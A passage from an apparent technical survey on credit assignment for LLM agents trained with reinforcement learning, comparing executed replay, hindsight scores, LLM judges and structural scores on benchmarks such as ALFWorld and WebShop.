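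This is better evidence than an annotator's reading of a log, but luck can still produce a wrong label. Suppose the agent fails in 20 per cent of fresh continuations without an error, and in 80 per cent after a serious one. If half of the planted errors are harmless, and each is kept if a single continuation fails, a fifth of the labels will mark a harmless step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that the benchmark's builders describe the replay as exact but do not report how often it matched the original runs.

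Some planted errors also leave more than one defensible answer. *DeFA* (2026), which tests three recent models on both benchmarks, reports this for some runs in Who&When Pro. Planted errors test only whether a method can find one serious mistake, but training also needs credit for the useful steps in successful runs and for actions that make a small difference.

### Measuring replay against itself

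Executed replay can measure effects of any size, but each measurement is noisy. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, therefore checked whether replay agrees with itself before using it to judge any score. (This is Haiyue Zhang, not the author of the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*.)

The audit covers four steps from each of 43 recorded runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. At each of these 172 steps, Zhang tried the recorded action and four alternatives, and let the model continue 16 times after each. The replay credit is the success rate after the recorded action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. Zhang then repeated everything with new random seeds, which gave two independent banks with 27,520 continuations in total (43 × 4 × 5 × 16 × 2).

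The next table compares the second bank, which always has 16 continuations per action, with increasingly large parts of the first. The Pearson correlation measures how well the sizes of the effects agree, and the Spearman correlation measures only how well their order agrees.

| Continuations per action in the first bank | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
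| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

More continuations made the sizes agree much better but barely improved the agreement in order. A small invented example shows how this can happen:

| Measured effect | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Second bank | 0.55 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The Pearson correlation here is 0.99 because the one large effect appears in both banks. The Spearman correlation is 0.2 because the other four effects are close to zero, so noise determines their order. Replay can therefore reliably identify the few steps that matter a great deal while being nearly useless for ranking the rest.

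Zhang's data are consistent with this explanation. Only 3 of the 172 effects in the second bank were distinguishable from zero, although the bounds were cautious because they allowed for error in all five success rates at once. The bounds had a median width of 0.589, so a typical step could have had an effect of more than 25 points without the audit detecting it.

The order of steps was more reliable within single runs, which is where credit scores are needed to compare them. Of the 258 pairs of steps from the same run, 108 were tied in at least one bank. The two banks agreed on the order of 103 of the other 150, or 69 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The median Spearman correlation within a run was 0.6, but 14 of the 43 runs had too many ties to calculate one. The pooled figure of 0.330 is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.134 to 0.517.

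### Do the scores agree with replay?

Zhang tested two kinds of score against replay. One is a hindsight score adapted from HCAPO, a method by Tan and colleagues that measures how probable an action looks once the outcome is known. The other comes from a judge, a 72-billion-parameter language model that reads the run and scores each step −1, 0 or 1.

This comparison used older replays with three continuations per action. The judge's median within-run correlation with replay was 0.114 (interval 0.027 to 0.168). Randomly rearranging the judge's scores rarely produced a value that high (p = 0.0024 after correction for testing two scores). The hindsight score's median correlation was 0.019 (interval −0.109 to 0.081), so the test did not show that it agrees with replay.

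For each run, Zhang also subtracted the correlation obtained from one stored random shuffle of the scores. The median difference was +0.026 for the judge and −0.103 for the hindsight score, and both intervals included zero. A single shuffle adds noise of its own, so this comparison is weaker evidence about whether the scores beat chance than the other test, which used 10,000 rearrangements. The best reading is that the judge has a weak but real association with replay, and that it is unresolved whether the hindsight score has one.

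Noise in the measurements explains part of the weak agreement. Using the first table and the standard correction for noise, we estimate that even a score that matched the true effects exactly would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.436/√0.736, or 0.51, with measurements based on three continuations. When Zhang used 16 continuations instead, the judge's median correlation rose to 0.775 and the hindsight score's to 0.200. However, the judge often gave every tested step the same score, so only 13 runs had a defined correlation, and the interval for the judge ran from 0 to 0.775.

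*GraphOPD* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger agreement for a score based on the structure of the run. A program links an earlier step to a later one if the later action mentions something the earlier step changed, such as an object the agent picked up. A step scores highly if many chains of these links lead into it. The method uses the score to help decide where a student model should imitate its teacher, which is a slightly older copy of the student.

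The test of the structural score covered 30 runs, with ten steps from each and four alternative actions per step. The score had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with the change in success, compared with 0.34 for the usual measure, how much the student and teacher disagree, and −0.06 for random scores. Of the steps it ranked in the top tenth, 48 per cent were also in the top tenth by measured effect.

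Lin and colleagues treat the replayed effects as ground truth, but Zhang's audit gives reason to doubt them unless the number of continuations is large. The comparison with random scores also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the result depends on a step's position in the run. Credit flows forward along the links, so late steps tend to score highly, and a different action may also do the most damage at late steps. A score based only on position would be a more demanding comparison.

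### When the judging set-up changes the sign

A judge can also be self-consistent but wrong. *Agent Step Value* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested whether a step that looks helpful under one judging set-up still looks helpful under another. An agent answered 100 medical questions in 11 steps each by searching PubMed, a database of research articles. A step's value is the judge's log odds for the correct answer after the step minus its log odds before.

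In one set-up, the judge sees the agent's current state directly. In the other, it also sees commentary on that state written by a language model. Zhang and Li give an invented example for a single search:

| Judge's log odds | Before the search | After the search | Value of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| State and commentary | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |

In the real data, the two set-ups disagreed about the sign of a step's value in 48.3 per cent of comparisons, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the judge scored the same step again under the same set-up, the sign changed only 0.3 per cent of the time. A developer who repeated a judgement and got the same answer would therefore be very confident in a sign that depends on the prompt.

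The average value changed from +0.163 with the state alone to −0.160 with the commentary. Zhang and Li think the commentary sometimes claims support for an answer before the agent has found any evidence, which makes the later search look useless. When they told the model to use only the retrieved sources, the average value of successful searches became positive again. The reversal of the average is less robust than the disagreement over individual steps, because it depends on how much weight each type of correct answer gets. The 48.3 per cent figure does not mean that half of the judgements were seriously wrong, because a sign can flip when both values are close to zero.

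Whether a judge helps training can depend on the set-up. *TRIAGE* (2026) has a language-model judge label each action as decisive progress, useful exploration, no progress or a step backwards, then adds a fixed bonus or penalty for each label to the standard GRPO advantage. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter agent, with the standard deviation over ten training runs. The judge is always Qwen3-8B.

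| Judging set-up | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| no judge (GRPO) | 79.6 ± 1.9 | 70.1 ± 2.3 |
| answers without reasoning first | 76.8 ± 2.1 | 65.4 ± 2.8 |
| reasons first, gives only a label | 83.1 ± 2.6 | 73.5 ± 2.5 |
| reasons first, must also cite evidence | 87.5 ± 2.4 | 77.2 ± 2.2 |

The last three rows use the same credit rule, but the results depend on the set-up. With the worst set-up, step credit made the agent worse than no step credit, and with the best, the agent gained 7 to 8 points. A training result for a judge-based method therefore applies to the particular judge and prompt used, not to the credit rule in general.

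### Choosing where to step in

A developer might use credit scores to decide where to rescue a failed run. Zhang tested this on the 30 failures in the audit by comparing four ways to choose one of the four steps. Two used a credit score each and chose the step it rated worst, one chose the step where the agent had stated the least confidence, and one chose at random. At the chosen step, the program took whichever of the four alternative actions had succeeded most often in the first bank. Zhang then used the second bank to measure how often that action succeeded.

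Using separate banks matters because the best of several noisy results is usually a lucky one. Suppose all four alternatives have a true success rate of 10 per cent. After 16 runs of each, the best observed rate will average about 18 per cent. If the method used the same runs to choose an alternative and to evaluate it, it would appear to gain 8 percentage points when the true gain is zero.

The hindsight score and the confidence selector each had a success rate 8.54 percentage points higher than rerunning the recorded action at the same step (interval 0.6 to 20.6 points), or 41 more successes in 480 runs.

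But changing the action at a random step, with the same rule for choosing the alternative, worked nearly as well, so this result doesn't show that the scores identified good steps to change. The advantage over random steps was 3.33 points for both the hindsight score and confidence (interval −2.1 to 13.3) and 3.54 points for the judge (interval 0 to 9.0). The two matching results are not independent, because hindsight and confidence picked the same step in 23 of the 30 runs.

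These intervals are consistent with either a useful advantage or none. If the true advantage is 3.33 points, distinguishing it from zero would take roughly five times as many failed runs. Zhang also removed the information about the outcome from the hindsight score, and recovery did not change. Taking the alternatives in their original order instead of using the success counts lowered recovery by 7.5 points. So most of the measured gain came from trying several actions and keeping the best.

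Even that explanation is uncertain. A further experiment on the same failures let the selectors choose from all 1,324 eligible steps and replaced the old continuations with two new banks. The success counts added only 0.83 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.8. Several things changed at once, so this does not refute the earlier result.

### Better credit or more training

Most evidence for credit methods comes from training, where fair comparisons are difficult because a new credit rule often changes how much the agent learns from each run as well as which steps it learns from. Suppose a successful run has ten turns and an advantage of 1. GRPO gives each turn a credit of 1, for a total of 10. A rule that gives a credit of 1 to the most important turn and none to the others updates the policy with a tenth of that total. If GRPO trains a better agent, the larger total may be the reason.

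Methods can also differ in how many useful examples they have. GRPO learns nothing from a group of runs with identical rewards, because every advantage is zero. A method that also scores single steps can still learn from such a group. Its lead over GRPO may come from having more examples, even if its scores are poor.

Zhang's own training test was too short, and its reward signal too sparse, to show whether hindsight helps. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model were trained for six updates, one with hindsight information in its step scores and one without. The copy with hindsight was 1.56 points ahead after three updates and 1.56 points behind after six. Rewards differed within only 7 of 96 groups of runs for the copy with hindsight, and within only 2 of 96 for the other.

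In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate these effects. An agent handles requests for a simulated shop by looking up customers and orders and then changing a database. The researchers trained the agent with each credit rule on the same recorded runs, using a single policy update, and limited the gradient to keep the updates the same size. The agent's score measures how many of a task's conditions it meets.

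| Credit rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| no training | 0.522 |
| 1 for full success, 0 otherwise | 0.484 |
| partial progress, equal credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| partial progress, credit on the turns that changed the database correctly | 0.510 |
| partial progress, the same credits moved to random turns | 0.513 |

Concentrating the credit made the agent worse than spreading it evenly, and choosing turns with visible progress instead of random ones made no detectable difference. (The last row covers only four of the five training seeds, on which random turns did better by 0.014, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.10.) The random version is a valuable control because it keeps the amount and concentration of credit and removes only the information about which turns deserve it. Any credit method meant to find the right steps should therefore do better than the same method with its scores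 shuffled.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to what the checking program can detect. It compares database states, so in 98 per cent of runs all the progress it detects falls on one turn, the one that makes the final change. But success takes five to eight tool calls, and the agent cannot exchange an order that it has not looked up. Crediting one turn leaves the others without any reinforcement. In a simulation of such chains, concentrating credit worked better than spreading it evenly only once the checker could detect about 80 per cent of the necessary steps.

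A later experiment with another model and a different benchmark held the total credit fixed and varied only how widely it was spread. The reference is an equal share for every turn:

| Where the credit goes | Success compared with equal shares |
|---|---|
| one turn | −4.8 points |
| steps the checker can see | −1.7 points |
| every tool call | +1.0 points |

The interval for the last row includes zero. Giving every turn the full advantage, as GRPO does, beat dividing it equally among the turns by 3.3 points and beat crediting a single turn by 8.1 points. About two fifths of the 8.1-point lead came from assigning more total credit, and the rest came from crediting more of the chain.

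This is good evidence against one kind of score, but finding the important steps could still be useful. The progress score gave the lookups no credit, although the task cannot succeed without them, so it was a poor measure of which turns mattered. The main experiments also stop after one update, before any difference in the agent's behaviour can affect the runs it learns from.

### Credit from watching and credit from intervening

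Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, provide a case where the right scores did matter. Their agent reads a long conversation and decides at each turn whether to save a fact, merge it with an earlier entry or do nothing. Another model later answers questions using the saved entries. An entry earns credit by its part in a correct answer:

- 0.3 if the answering model retrieved it
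- 0.6 if the model also cited it
- 1 if deleting it also makes the answer wrong

An entry gets −1 if the model cited it in a wrong answer and deleting it makes the answer right. Deletion is an intervention, unlike retrieval and citation, which are observations. It is a small executed replay that reruns only the answer.

On 975 questions about five new conversations, an agent trained only on the final result scored 63.4 per cent. Adding credit from observations raised the score to 70.2 per cent, and then adding the deletion tests raised it to 77.5 per cent.

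Better credit may be only one of several causes of the 6.8-point gain. Nearly half of the groups of runs had identical final results, so the agent trained on results alone had far fewer useful examples. The other agent also had a second model scoring its decisions and a penalty for missing facts.

The gain of 7.3 points is more convincing, because only the deletion results changed and Jia and colleagues ran the right controls. Scaling up the observational credit to match gave 70.6 per cent, and shuffling the deletion results gave 70.5 per cent. Both scores are almost the same as with observation alone, so the gain depended on knowing which entries the answers needed. On a second benchmark, the three scores were 66.0, 72.5 and 79.0 per cent.

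They also compared their credit with full replay for 300 memory decisions and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. Redundancy explains part of the remaining gap. In 32 per cent of the tests, deleting an entry did not change the answer, usually because another entry held the same fact, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. A cited entry therefore keeps a credit of 0.6 even if deleting it does not change the answer.

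In Lin and colleagues' work, the result of the shuffled control varies by model. The table shows results with the structural score, with its values shuffled among the steps, and without the score.

| Model and task | Structural score | Shuffled | No structural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ALFWorld | 91.9 | 85.9 | 87.5 |
| 7B, WebShop | 83.6 | 78.1 | 79.6 |
| 1.7B, search questions | 42.9 | 40.1 | 32.4 |

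For the larger model, wrongly placed scores gave worse results than no scores, which suggests that placing them correctly produced the gain. For the small model on search questions, shuffled scores kept 7.7 points of the 10.5-point gain, so most of it came from weighting the steps unevenly, regardless of which steps mattered. The shuffled and reduced versions each had only one training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

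### Can a score train well and still rank steps wrongly?

One defense of hindsight scores against Zhang's audit is that training does not need them to rank the steps correctly, which Zhang accepts. For example, using a different baseline at each step can change the ranking without changing the average update.

Suppose an agent's action at one step has an advantage of 0.4 and its action at a later step has an advantage of 0.1. A method that adds 0.5 to the credit of every possible action at the later step will score the two actions 0.4 and 0.6. This ranks the less important action higher, which would mislead anyone using the scores to explain the run. But the added 0.5 is the same for every action at that step, so it acts as a baseline and the average update does not change.

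A score can also identify important steps but be a poor guide to which steps to train on, because the teacher may have nothing useful to add there. In Lin and colleagues' audit, the disagreement between student and teacher had a correlation of 0.34 with replay, well above chance. Yet a 7-billion-parameter agent trained to imitate its teacher only at the steps with the most disagreement did 1.5 to 3.2 points worse than one trained at randomly chosen steps.

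The defence covers only errors that are the same for every action in a given state. If a score overrates a harmful action relative to the alternatives at the same step, the error does not cancel, and training will favour that action. Comparing different actions at one step is therefore a more relevant replay test for a score meant for training than ranking the steps of a run. Zhang's banks contain such comparisons, with five actions at each of 172 steps, but 16 continuations per action are enough to detect only large differences.
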